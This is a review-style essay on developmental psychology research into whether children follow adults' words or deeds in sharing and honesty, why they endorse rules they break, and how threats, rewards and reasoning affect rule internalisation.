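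The results may differ because of what the adults said. Rosenhan's adult told the child which standard to follow in the task they were doing, whereas a remark about the value of generosity leaves the child to decide what to give. *Give as I give* (Blake, Corbit and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1973 experiment in which a generous adult repeatedly told children that they really "should" give when their turn came. The children gave more than half of what they had. In several other studies, including Bryan and Walbek's, children saw an adult give more than half but on average gave less than half themselves.

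Not every experiment found that an adult's example makes children more generous. *The Elicitation and Durability of Altruistic Behavior in Children* (1967) describes a test of private donations in which some children only watched an adult give and others also practised giving. Those who only watched were not significantly more generous than the control group. The researchers concluded that watching isn't enough when children have a fair amount to lose.

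In a 1983 experiment with 54 kindergartners and 54 sixth-graders, neither what an adult said nor what the adult did significantly affected how much the children gave to charity. High stakes can't explain this result, because the children had won only a nominal sum in a game. But the experiment divided a modest number of children among several conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

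Preaching can also work without an example, if it gives children a reason. In Eisenberg and Geisheker's *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher* (1979), adults spoke about sharing to 278 third and fourth graders. Some adults appealed to empathy, others to what people ought to do, and others said something neutral. The children could then donate part of their earnings anonymously. The appeal to empathy made them more generous, whoever delivered it.

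The adult's identity did matter in other ways. An adult the children expected to teach at their school could persuade them to be generous, but their own principal was not especially persuasive. In a further study of 77 third-graders, children who saw an incompetent adult behave generously gave less than the control group, even though nothing the adult said contradicted the good example.

### Generous and stingy parents

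Blake and colleagues tested the effect of example alone on children aged three to eight. They recruited 163 parents and children in Boston parks and 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India. Each parent had ten sweets to divide with another person. The researchers had privately asked some parents to give away nine and others to give away one while the child watched. In the control group, parents made their choice behind a screen. All the children then divided ten sweets of their own behind the screen, after answering questions to check that they knew nobody could see.

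| | Boston | Rural India |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly one sweet, control group | 2% | 0% |
| Gave exactly one sweet after seeing a stingy parent | 25% | 43% |
| Gave more than half, control group | 8% | 7% |
| Gave more than half after seeing a generous parent | 7% | 43% |

A parent's stingy example reduced children's giving in both India and Boston, but a generous example increased it only in India. The control groups gave similar amounts, so the difference wasn't due to Indian children being more generous to begin with. In India, neither example affected three- and four-year-olds, but both affected children aged five and older. In Boston, the stingy example reduced giving at every age.

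Blake and colleagues suggest that Indian children may take a parent's way of doing a task as the proper one, while American children see it as one option. American children also tend to think nobody needs to give more than an equal split. The two groups differed in wealth, schooling and much else, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Most parents in both places said children learn to share mainly from their parents, but in Boston a parent's generosity had no measurable effect on the child's sharing.

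These results affect how we should interpret experiments with hypocrites. When an adult preaches sharing but keeps all her sweets, her example and the child's self-interest both favour keeping them. A child who keeps hers may have concluded that the adult doesn't believe in sharing, or may just have found an excuse. An adult who preaches greed but gives generously provides a better test of whether children follow words or deeds, because the child has to give something up to follow the deed.

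### When a group does one thing and applauds another

Adults also reveal what they approve of by how they react to other people, so a young child may have to choose between following what a group does and following what it seems to like. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014), Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker showed three-year-olds videos of five adults taking toys out of unfamiliar containers. Four used a slow method with unnecessary steps, and the fifth used a quicker one. The four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference.

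The children preferred the slow method regardless of how the group had reacted to the quick one. When the group disapproved, its actions and its reaction both favoured the slow method. The result is more interesting when the group approved, because the children still copied what most of the adults had done.

But the four adults in that case were not hypocrites, since a person can applaud someone else's method without thinking their own is wrong. The study also had only 44 children, 11 in each of four conditions, so it could have missed a fairly large effect of the group's reaction. Turner and colleagues themselves describe an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Andrew Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds were less likely to copy an action that had angered another adult if that adult could see them. Very young children can therefore take disapproval into account, at least while the person who disapproves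 is watching.

### Adults who lie to children

Honesty is probably the rule children most often see adults preach and break. Parents around the world value honesty highly, but in *Parenting by Lying*, Setoh, Low and colleagues (2023) report that parents commonly lie to their children to influence their feelings or behaviour. *Exposure to Parenting by Lying in Childhood* reports that 84% of parents in the United States do this. It also describes Mayan farmers in southern Mexico who told their children about rabid animals to stop them from wandering off.

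In *Follow the liar* (2014), Hays and Carver tested whether an adult's lie affects children's honesty. They told half the children a lie, then asked every child not to peek at a toy and gave them a chance to peek. Afterwards, the children could admit to peeking or deny it. School-age children were more likely to peek, and more likely to lie about it, if the adult had lied to them. The lie made no difference to preschoolers.

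The older children may have concluded that honesty mattered less in this situation than adults usually claim. They may also have felt less obliged to be honest with an adult who had lied to them, while still believing they should be honest with others. A different adult could run the second part of the experiment to separate these explanations. If the children felt less obliged only towards the liar, they should be as honest with the new adult as children who had heard no lie. The preschoolers may not have realised that the adult had lied, in which case their behaviour doesn't show whether noticing an adult break the rule would influence them.

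Evidence about parents' lies at home is weaker. In the study of childhood exposure, adults who remembered their parents lying more also said that they lied to their parents more. According to the study's *Corrigendum*, this relationship explained 8% of the variation in a sample of about 50 people, and the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Adults who lie to their parents may remember their childhoods differently, or parents and children may resemble each other for other reasons.

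Words can promote honesty too. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* reports that preschoolers can become more honest after hearing stories about honesty, although it describes earlier evidence on such stories as limited and controversial. Children can't check the conduct of a story's narrator, so the result doesn't show that the same words would work from a parent they had caught lying.

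### Do costly actions make words believable?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has proposed that learners should attend to deeds because people can gain by persuading others of things they don't believe themselves. Learners should look for actions that someone who didn't hold the belief would have reason to avoid, which Henrich calls credibility-enhancing displays. In an example from *Explaining costly religious practices*, a person's claim that blue mushrooms are safe to eat is more credible if that person also eats them.

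Suppose people who think a mushroom is safe always say so and always eat it, while people who think it is poisonous call it safe one time in five and eat it one time in a hundred. Hearing someone call the mushroom safe then multiplies by 5 the odds that they believe it, and seeing them eat it multiplies those odds by 100. For the same reason, an adult who gives away most of their sweets provides better evidence of believing in sharing than one who only recommends it.

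In Henrich's model, a belief and the practice it justifies spread together through a population. People are more likely to copy a trait if it is common and if those who have it are successful. The model can explain why practices spread even when they require sacrifice, since each person who performs one makes the belief behind it more convincing.

The idea fits some of the experiments with children. The children Rosenhan studied followed the strict standard best when the adult also kept to it, and in the 1973 experiment children gave unusually large amounts when a generous adult told them they should. The theory is also consistent with children's reluctance to follow an incompetent adult, because it predicts that learners prefer successful people. It does not obviously explain why those children gave less than the control group.

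Eisenberg and Geisheker's results are harder to explain, because their appeals to empathy worked without any sacrifice by the speaker. A defender of the theory could reply that these appeals didn't depend on trust, because a child who hears how sad another child is can see for herself why she should help, whatever the speaker believes. Sacrifices should matter most when children can't check a claim, as with a food taboo or a religious belief. On this reading, the theory holds for fewer rules than the saying "actions speak louder than words" suggests.

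The Boston families are a different problem for the theory. Children gave no more than usual after their parents gave away nine of their ten sweets, but gave less after their parents kept nine, even though keeping them required no sacrifice. A defender of the theory could say that the generous parents hadn't preached anything for their actions to support, and that giving away sweets from an experimenter is hardly a sacrifice. But that doesn't explain the stingy parents' influence. The most obvious explanation is that the children wanted to keep the sweets.

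## Why do children endorse rules they then break?

A four-year-old will often say that she should share her stickers equally, then keep most of them. Psychologists call this difference between the rule someone endorses and what that person does the judgement-behaviour gap. Research on the gap bears on whether a child has made a rule her own. A child who endorses sharing but doesn't share may only be telling adults what they like to hear, or she may believe in sharing but want the stickers more.

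### Four stickers

The clearest evidence of the gap comes from *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013). The researchers gave four scented stickers to each of 161 children, aged three to eight, at the Boston Museum of Science. Some of the children could give any number to another child who would visit later. Others imagined having this choice and said how many they either *should* or *would* give. The researchers also asked some children how many stickers another child in the same situation should have given them, or had given them.

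| Average number of stickers, out of four | Age 3–4 | Age 5–6 | Age 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I should give" | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "I would give" | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Gave | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| "Another child should give" | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| "Another child gave" (a guess) | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

At every age, children said they should give about half. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing it.

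The first three rows each come from different children, so they compare groups. But the children who gave stickers away also said what another child should give, which allows a comparison within each child. Among three- and four-year-olds, 70% gave less than they said another child should give. This fell to 58% at five and six, and 24% at seven and eight. The 70% figure is rough because only 11 of the youngest children had a real choice.

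### Do they know the rule?

A child who picked a number from zero to four at random would average two, so an average close to two doesn't prove that three-year-olds know the rule. The reasons children gave are better evidence. When three- and four-year-olds explained what they should give, 90% of the reasons the researchers could classify were about fairness, kindness or making others happy.

Young children did worse when Chen, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Chinese preschoolers follow adults' suggestions?*, asked them which of two ways of dividing ten chocolates was fair. Of the five- and six-year-olds, 95% chose an equal split over keeping all ten. Only 52% of the three- and four-year-olds did, about what guessing would produce. Some may have been defending what they had done, since all the children had just divided ten chocolates of their own and an adult had advised half of them to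 keep everything. But nearly all the older children chose the equal split after the same procedure.

The younger children's answers also had little to do with their behaviour. The reported figures imply that every three- or four-year-old who said an equal split was fair had given away less than half, and that every one who said it was fair to keep everything had given some away.

A three-year-old may know that she ought to give something without knowing that "fair" means half. Ignorance could therefore explain part of the gap at three or four. It can't explain much of it at five or six, when nearly all children know the rule. Children that age in Boston still gave away little more than a quarter of their stickers.

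The children in Boston set roughly the same standard for themselves as for others, which suggests they didn't think the rule applied only to other people. They also guessed that other children had given at least half, which suggests they didn't think everyone else broke the rule. The guess is weaker evidence, because they were guessing how many stickers they were about to receive and may have been hopeful.

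### Do they expect to do better?

Young children did not expect to follow the equal-sharing rule they had endorsed. They predicted that they would give less than half of their stickers. If the gap arose because they meant to share equally and then failed, they should have predicted an equal split. Their predictions also did not differ significantly from what other children their age gave. The youngest may have been a little optimistic, since they predicted nearly twice as many stickers as their peers gave, and the groups were too small to rule this out.

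### Is it weak self-control?

A child may want to follow the rule but find the stickers too tempting. Smith and colleagues tested this with two games. In one, children had to say "night" when shown a picture of the sun and "day" when shown the moon. In the other, they had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Children who did better at the day-night game gave slightly more stickers (r = 0.26), but older children were better at the game and also gave more. Once the researchers allowed for age, the connection disappeared. The bear-dragon game was too easy to reveal much, as the average score was 11 out of 12.

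The researchers also thought that children's accurate predictions counted against weak self-control as the explanation, because a child whose willpower fails at the last minute should have expected to do better. This doesn't quite follow, since a smoker who wants to quit can correctly predict that he will smoke tomorrow. The predictions show that children aren't surprised by their own selfishness, but they don't show whether the children could have resisted it.

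Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, tried to change children's self-control instead of measuring it. They played 64 Korean children aged three and four a story in which a mother tells her child not to eat any sweets before dinner. The story ended either with the child sitting in front of the sweets, longing for them and waiting, or with the child going off to play with Lego. Each listener then divided seven stickers between themselves and a child they didn't know. An experimenter, who didn't know which version the listener had heard, looked at the wall while they did this.

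Children who had heard about the struggle gave away 3.03 stickers on average, compared with 1.75 for the rest. The two groups had similar views on how many stickers it would be fair for another child to give (4.70 and 4.42) and reported similar moods. The story seems to have changed what children did without changing the rule they endorsed.

Other experiments also link sharing to self-control. Lee and Song describe work by Nikolaus Steinbeis in which children aged six to nine shared less after a task that taxed their self-control. He and Harriet Over found that children of this age shared more after stories about resisting temptation.

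These results only partly conflict with those from Boston. Self-control could affect how much a four-year-old gives on a particular day without explaining why eight-year-olds give more. It is also unclear what the story changed. The child obeys the mother in both versions, but only one dwells on his belief that he has to obey and the effort he makes to do so. Lee and Song accept that this may have made listeners more motivated to follow social norms, or led them to think the experimenter expected good behaviour. Priming experiments with adults have often failed to replicate, so this result, from 64 children, also needs repeating.

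### Do they give the rule too little weight?

Smith and colleagues conclude that young children accept the rule but give it little weight against their own wishes, and that they give it more weight as they get older. They draw on the reasons children gave for what they had actually done with their stickers. At three and four, only 20% of the reasons were about fairness or kindness, and the rest were about what the children wanted. The figure was 47% at five and six, and 81% at seven and eight. In a statistical model, this change in reasons accounted for the whole increase in sharing with age.

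The model is less convincing than it seems, because the children's reasons may just describe what they had already done. A child who had kept all four of her stickers couldn't say "then it will be equal", as a child who had given away two could. The model also fits suspiciously well. The standardised coefficient linking reasons to sharing was 0.96, when 1 would normally mean a perfect match. The researchers acknowledge that children may have made up their reasons afterwards.

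Saying that children give a rule too little weight is also circular if the only evidence is that they break it. But researchers can test the explanation. If children weigh a rule against what they give up by following it, they should follow it more often when they have to give up less.

### Does the gap depend on cost?

Children share much less when sharing leaves less for themselves. Smith and colleagues describe a study in seven cultures in which children divided things either between two dolls or between themselves and an adult. In most of the cultures, even three-year-olds split things equally between the dolls, but they hoarded when they could keep some for themselves.

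Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s Inequity Aversion in Procedural Justice Context*, found a similar contrast. In northern China, 96 children each chose which of two wheels to use to divide a large and a small eraser between themselves and a toy sheep. One wheel gave both an equal chance of getting the large eraser. The other favoured the sheep in one round and the child in another.

| Chose the fair wheel | Age 4 | Age 6 | Age 8 |
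|---|---|---|---|
| When the other wheel favoured the sheep | 63% | 88% | 69% |
| When the other wheel favoured the child | 31% | 16% | 47% |

Six-year-olds were keen on fairness when it protected them and mostly abandoned it when it didn't. A purely selfish child would make the same choices as they did in the first row, so those choices aren't evidence that they care about fairness. The eight-year-olds were more even-handed, but about half of them still took the wheel that favoured them. This suggests that equal sharing by seven- and eight-year-olds in Boston doesn't mean the gap has closed permanently. A wheel may also make selfishness easier, since the child can leave the result to chance.

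White lies are another useful comparison because the liar usually has little to gain. A child who admits that a drawing is disappointing loses nothing herself, but she may hurt the person who drew it. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, a study of Chinese children, four- and five-year-olds told fewer white lies than nine- to eleven-year-olds. Children of all ages were more likely to tell one if the other person was present. The older children were also more likely to tell the truth when it would serve the other person's long-term interests, especially if that person was absent.

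Some four-year-olds may tell the truth because they don't realise it would hurt, or because they don't think of a kind lie in time. Their truthfulness therefore doesn't show that they are honest whenever honesty has little downside for them. The older children seem to have broken the rule after weighing honesty against kindness, and self-interest is a poor explanation of why they broke it.

Children also lie to protect someone from a wrong. In *Young children will lie to prevent a moral transgression* (2018), children aged five to eight met a character who was looking for another child. The older ones were more likely to send him the wrong way if he meant to steal a toy than if he meant to give cookies. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* found that four- and five-year-olds judged an untrue statement more kindly, and were more likely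 to think they would make it themselves, if it benefited both people than if it benefited only the speaker.

In that last study, what children approved of and what they expected to do changed together, so there was no gap to explain. A child who says "lying is wrong" and then lies to a thief may always have thought the rule had exceptions, in which case she isn't breaking it. A researcher who asked only about lying in general would miss those exceptions.

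### Knowing that lying is wrong

Lying to hide one's own misdeeds is harder to excuse. Talwar, Lee and colleagues studied this kind of lying in *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (2002) because many North American courts question child witnesses about lying before letting them testify. The courts assume that a child who understands why lying is wrong is more likely to tell the truth.

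In three experiments with about 400 children aged three to seven, an experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, then left them alone with it. Most peeked. When she came back, she asked whether they had. The children also heard a story about Katy, who ate a forbidden sweet and denied it. They were asked what they would say if they had broken a glass their mother had told them not to play with. The table shows the results of the first experiment.

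| | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would own up to breaking the glass | 32% | 61% | 88% | 83% | 100% |
| Owned up to peeking, among those who peeked | 63% | 16% | 20% | 5% | 16% |

Older children were more likely to say they would confess, but after the age of three, few of those who had peeked actually confessed. Three-year-olds may have confessed because they were not yet good at deceiving people, since other research finds that children show clear signs of intending to deceive only from about age four.

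The children in the sticker study predicted their own selfishness, but the older children here either misjudged themselves or gave the answer they thought adults wanted. Talwar and colleagues raise the second possibility. The situations also differ, since an imaginary broken glass carries no real risk of trouble, while the stickers were in front of the children when they made their predictions.

In the first and third experiments, children's answers about Katy and the glass didn't predict which of them would lie. In the second, children who lied were more likely than those who confessed to recognise Katy's denial as a lie. But most children answered the questions correctly, which makes any benefit of understanding hard to detect. Three-year-olds' answers varied more, but no analysis compared more than 23 children of that age. The safest conclusion is that knowing lying is wrong doesn't stop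 most children from lying, though it may make a small difference.

Promising made a bigger difference. Among the children who had peeked in the third experiment, 75% lied after discussing Katy and the glass, compared with 59% of those who had simply promised to tell the truth. A promise seems to add weight to a rule the child already knows. It may give her a second reason to be honest, because lying would now also break her word, or it may show her that the adult takes the matter seriously.

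Reminding children of a rule seems to do less than getting them to commit to it. Discussing lies before the peeking game made no significant difference in the first experiment. Lee and Song asked half of their children to share as many stickers as they *wanted* and half to share as many as they *should*, and the averages were almost identical (2.37 and 2.41). Age may matter, because Steinbeis and Over found that children aged six to nine did give more when asked to share as they should.

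### The happy victimiser

Children who know an act is wrong don't always expect it to feel bad. In a typical study, researchers tell children a story about a child who hurts someone to get a toy, then ask how that child feels. Four- and five-year-olds often say he feels good because he got what he wanted, even though they know he did wrong. Psychologists call this the happy victimiser phenomenon. *When Being Bad Feels Good*, a review of research on positive emotions and antisocial behaviour, reports that children usually begin to expect bad feelings at six or seven. *The Role of Social Value Orientation in Chinese Adolescents’ Moral Emotion Attribution* puts the change at seven or eight, but adds that some people past that age still reason like happy victimisers.

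Many researchers see the change as a sign that children have begun to care about the rule as well as know it. It comes at about the same age at which children in Boston began to share equally, and in both cases children stop talking mainly about what somebody wanted. But a five-year-old who calls a fictional thief happy may only be describing the sort of person who steals.

To get around this problem, researchers can ask children about themselves. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, van Dijk, Poorthuis and Malti (2017) asked Dutch children aged four to nine how they would feel if they were the wrongdoer. They identified bullies from classmates' reports and compared two accounts of them. In the first, only bullies who aren't bullied themselves are especially likely to expect to feel happy after hurting someone. In the second, bullies who are also victims expect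 this too, and both groups share other traits, such as a readiness to assume that people mean harm. The second account fitted the data better. This suggests that some children expect that they themselves would enjoy a misdeed, not just that a villain in a story would. But the researchers tested each account as a whole, so the result is weak evidence about happy feelings in particular.

*When Being Bad Feels Good* cites an analysis of 42 studies, with over 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, which found a link between the emotions participants attributed to wrongdoers and the participants' own antisocial behaviour. Children who expect to feel guilty may hold back for that reason. The link may also arise because children who often get what they want by hurting others learn that it can feel good.

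Children may feel differently after a real decision. Chen and colleagues found that the less children had given relative to what they called fair, the worse they said they felt, even at ages three and four (r = 0.64). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children break rules happily. But the children reported their feelings to the adult who had advised them on what to do with the chocolates, so some may have been trying to look sorry.

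### A century of weak correlations

Psychologists were already studying this gap in the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In one test, pupils marked their own work, unaware that the researchers had already copied their answers. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with an average correlation of about 0.2 between different tests. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of habits tied to particular situations, with little sign of a general trait.

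If honest acts are so weakly related to one another, a child's moral views can hardly predict each of them well. Talwar and colleagues cite Hartshorne and May, along with Augusto Blasi's 1980 review of research on moral reasoning and action, as evidence that moral development rarely predicts conduct. But Blasi himself concluded that reasoning and action are statistically related. About three quarters of the more than 70 studies he reviewed found some relationship, although the support was weaker for honesty and altruism than for differences between delinquents and other young people. The relationship is modest, and moral reasoning is commonly estimated to explain about 10% of the variation in behaviour, a correlation of about 0.3.

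Critics such as J. Philippe Rushton argued that these correlations are low partly because a single act is an unreliable measure of a person. A normally honest child may cheat once because she slept badly or sat next to a friend who was cheating. If different tests correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* tests is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, one test has a reliability of 0.2 and an average of ten has a reliability of 0.71. Suppose children's moral views correlate at 0.6 with their general honesty, and an interview measures those views perfectly. A researcher who observes a single act will find a correlation of about 0.6 × √0.2 = 0.27, while one who averages ten acts will find about 0.6 × √0.71 = 0.51. Rushton pointed to this effect in Hartshorne and May's data. Single tests of helpfulness correlated with each other at only about 0.2, but a combination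 of five correlated at 0.61 with children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

This criticism applies to the peeking experiments, which observed each child's honesty only once and so could easily have missed a connection between understanding and lying. It doesn't explain the sticker results, because chance makes some children give more than usual and others less, but doesn't pull the average for a whole age group far below what the group says is right.

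### When is a child insincere?

A child who breaks a rule they endorsed wasn't necessarily pretending to hold it. If the younger children in Boston had only been saying what the experimenter wanted to hear, they should also have said they would share equally. Instead they predicted they would keep most of the stickers. Young children also share equally when they lose nothing by it. Both findings suggest that they hold the rule but let their own wishes outweigh it.

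The older children who said they would own up to breaking a glass and then lied about peeking give more reason for doubt. They described themselves to an adult as honest and deceived her in the same session. Even so, they may have believed that lying is wrong but feared the consequences of confessing, and the effect of a promise suggests that at least a few of them cared somewhat about honesty. The case for insincerity would be stronger if a child praised honesty to adults but lied even when she had nothing to lose by telling the truth and the lie would help nobody.

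To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask the same child what she should do and what she will do, then observe her several times, varying how much she must give up to follow the rule. They would also need to let her choose in private. The children in Boston gave away their stickers in front of the experimenter, so some of the older ones may have shared equally because she was watching, although in other experiments sharing increased with age even when children chose in private.

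## When does a rule become the child's own?

Psychologists say a child has internalised a rule when it guides what she does without supervision or reward. To test this, researchers give children a rule and leave them alone, or vary the threats, rewards, reasons and audiences that might be making them follow it.

### Eager and reluctant obedience

Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues distinguish two ways toddlers obey. In committed compliance, the child takes up the parent's aim and pursues it eagerly. In situational compliance, she cooperates but needs the parent to keep prompting her.

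Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. In the clean-up task, each mother asked her child to put away a large number of toys. In the forbidden-toy task, she told the child not to touch some attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach, then enforced this while the two of them played and had a snack. Observers scored what the child mostly did in each 30 seconds:

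| | Clean-up | Forbidden toys |
|---|---|---|
| Committed compliance | Picks up toys eagerly and moves to the next pile unprompted | Looks without touching, turns away, or says something like "no touch" |
| Situational compliance | Works half-heartedly, or only after the mother steps in | Stops touching when told, but soon drifts back to the shelf |

Children found it much easier to leave forbidden toys alone than to tidy up. At 45 months, they showed committed compliance in 85% of the scored periods with the forbidden toys, but in only 29% of those during clean-up.

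When the children were 33 and 45 months old, their mothers then asked them to finish tidying and left them alone for five minutes. At every age, the mothers also repeated the rule about the forbidden toys, gave the child a dull sorting task and left the child alone with the toys for eight minutes. One minute in, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left.

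Children who had shown more committed compliance with their mothers behaved better when alone. The correlations within each task were highest at 45 months, at 0.44 for tidying and 0.38 for the forbidden toys, so committed compliance explained about 19% and 14% of the variation. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlation with behaviour alone at any age. When the researchers averaged the scores across ages and allowed for the child's sex and how forcefully the mother exercised control, committed compliance still predicted both tidying (standardised coefficient 0.37) and not touching the toys (0.26). Children who showed more situational compliance with the forbidden toys were worse at resisting them when alone (−0.24). *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, also found that committed but not situational compliance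 in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age.

### What does obeying alone show?

These results support the distinction between the two kinds of compliance, but they don't show that the eager children had developed a general conscience. Committed compliance during clean-up didn't predict leaving the forbidden toys alone once the researchers took the other measures into account, and committed compliance with the forbidden toys didn't predict tidying. Some children may simply have liked tidying. Kochanska and colleagues controlled for each child's interest in the forbidden toys but had no similar control for clean-up.

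A child may also leave a toy alone because she is timid or good at resisting temptation. Committed compliance with the ban on touching the toys was more common among fearful children and those with better self-control. Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, similarly found that German children with better self-control scored higher on internalisation, although the scores came from their mothers. Timidity and self-control are less likely to explain tidying, because fearful children were no more committed to it than others and self-control made little difference.

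The children also knew that their mothers were next door and would come back and see whether the toys had been put away, so a child could tidy up alone to avoid trouble later.

A child who follows a rule even when she is sure that nobody would find out if she broke it may still not agree with it. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, an analysis of a Chinese text that teaches children how to behave, draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation. A child may obey to escape punishment, to avoid shame, or because she understands why the rule matters. Shame can make her obey even when nobody is watching, because she has begun to supervise herself. If she is left alone with forbidden toys and doesn't touch them, an observer can't tell whether she would be ashamed to or sees a good reason not to.

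It is also unclear how committed compliance would lead to internalisation. Kochanska and colleagues suggest that toddlers want both to cooperate and to be independent, and that a child who adopts her mother's aim can do both. Kochanska (2002), *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, proposes that willing compliance leads to internalisation because children who comply willingly come to see themselves as good. The data supported this only for boys and only for prohibitions.

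Heyes's reward-based account would also explain eager obedience. Actions that have often led to a hug can become rewarding in themselves, so a two-year-old could happily tidy up alone without thinking she ought to.

Situational compliance may still be a step towards internalisation. In a study of 1,364 American children, *From compliance to self‐regulation* describes a progression from situational to committed compliance and then to full self-regulation. This progression is compatible with Kochanska's results, since most children could pass through a stage of needing prompts even if those who need the most prompting at a given age aren't the ones who do best alone.

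### Mild and severe threats

A severe threat may do less than a mild one to keep a child away from a toy once the threat is gone. The textbook chapter *changing attitudes by changing behavior* describes an experiment in which children rated some toys and an experimenter then forbade them to play with one. He threatened some children harshly and others mildly before leaving the room. No child played with the toy. Afterwards, the mildly threatened children liked the toy less than they had at the start, and less than the harshly threatened children did.

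In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested whether such a difference would last. He forbade children to play with a very desirable toy robot, threatening some mildly and others severely, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, he offered the robot again, without a threat, to the children who had resisted playing with it. Those who had received the mild threat were less likely to play with it than those who had received the severe one.

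Freedman's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their attitudes. A child who leaves a robot she wants alone because of a severe threat has an obvious reason. If the threat was mild, she has to find another reason, and may decide that she didn't like the robot so much. Self-perception theory makes the same prediction without assuming any discomfort. In this theory, people often infer their attitudes from their actions, so a child who notices that she left the robot alone for no strong reason concludes that she didn't much want it.

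On either explanation, she may have internalised an opinion about the robot instead of a rule, since a child who finds it boring needs no rule to avoid it. The children who played with it weeks later may not have been breaking a rule either, since they could reasonably have thought that the ban ended with the threat. Third-party protest would help to separate these possibilities, because a child who thinks that nobody should touch the robot ought to object when another child picks it up, while one who has lost interest in it has no reason to mind.

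### Rewards for drawing and helping

Rewards can also give children a reason to act that disappears when the reward does. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied children aged three to five who already enjoyed drawing. Some drew for a promised reward, some received the same reward as a surprise afterwards, and some got nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, only the children who had expected one were less interested in drawing. Their interest seems to have fallen because they had drawn for the sake of a reward, not because they had received one.

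Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. One explanation is that children look back on what they did, see the reward as reason enough for it, and conclude that they weren't doing it for fun. Another is that they experience the reward as a bribe or a form of control.

*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) lists several replications of the effect in preschool and elementary school children. Meta-analyses have disagreed about how widely it applies. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards do little harm in general, and found a small negative effect only when people expected a material reward just for doing the task. In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 experiments and found that expected material rewards of several kinds reduced how much people chose to do an activity later.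 The drawing experiment is among the cases where Cameron and Pierce also accepted a negative effect.

Drawing is a pastime, and children might respond differently when they are rewarded for doing something good. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an adult drop things such as pens and reach for them without success. Some toddlers who picked them up were rewarded with a cube that operated a jingling machine. The adult praised others and did not respond to the rest. The 36 toddlers who had helped five times then had nine more chances to help without rewards or praise, and they usually had to stop playing with a musical toy to do so.

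| What the adult had done earlier | Trials in which toddlers later helped |
|---|---|
| Gave a cube | 53% |
| Praised the child | 81% |
| Did not respond | 89% |

Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers are intrinsically motivated to help and that material rewards weaken this motivation. The high rate of helping among toddlers who had received no response is good evidence that they didn't need an immediate reward. The low rate among those who had received cubes is harder to interpret, because they had learned to expect a cube and may have been disappointed or confused when the adult stopped offering one. Even so, only two of the 12 stopped helping completely.

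Ulber and colleagues found a similar effect when three-year-olds had to give something up. A child and a puppet worked together to get marbles, and a staged accident gave the child three and the puppet one. The puppet offered some children a gift for evening out the split. When the gifts stopped, these children shared marbles less often than the others. Later, each child received six stickers and could give some to the puppet. Five of the 16 children who had received gifts refused to give any, compared with one of 16 who had received praise and none of 16 who had received neither. The children might have been retaliating against the puppet for withdrawing the gifts, so in a second study the experimenter gave the gifts instead, and rewards still reduced sharing.

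In a student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata (2024) repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and reported that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. But nearly all the toddlers in the original study also kept helping at least sometimes, so counting the children who stop completely is not a sensitive test of whether rewards reduce helping.

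Rewards sometimes increase helping. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Joseph Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when they were promised a reward. According to the paper, the later studies got a different result because the children in them acted first and were rewarded afterwards. That doesn't fit the procedures well, because the adult offered the cube while she was still reaching, and the puppet named the gift before the child shared. A better explanation is that Guttmann's team measured helping while the reward was still available, and the later studies measured it after the rewards had ended. A reward can therefore increase good behaviour and still leave a child less inclined to behave well without it.

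Lepper and colleagues pointed out that the overjustification effect arises only when people already want to do the activity. A reward for sharing may therefore make a child who likes to share want to do it less, but it may give a child who never shares a reason to start.

### Do reasons work better than force?

Parents can also explain a rule. The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished between power assertion, which includes threats, punishment and physical force, and induction, which means giving reasons that point out how the child's action affected the victim. "You made him cry when you knocked his tower down" is an induction.

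Hoffman thought that power assertion makes a child worry about what will happen to her, while induction makes her think about the person she hurt. She feels guilty because she sympathizes with the victim and knows she caused the harm. Later she may remember the reason but forget that it came from a parent, so it feels like her own idea. Some pressure may be necessary to make her listen, but too much will leave her too frightened or angry to take in the explanation.

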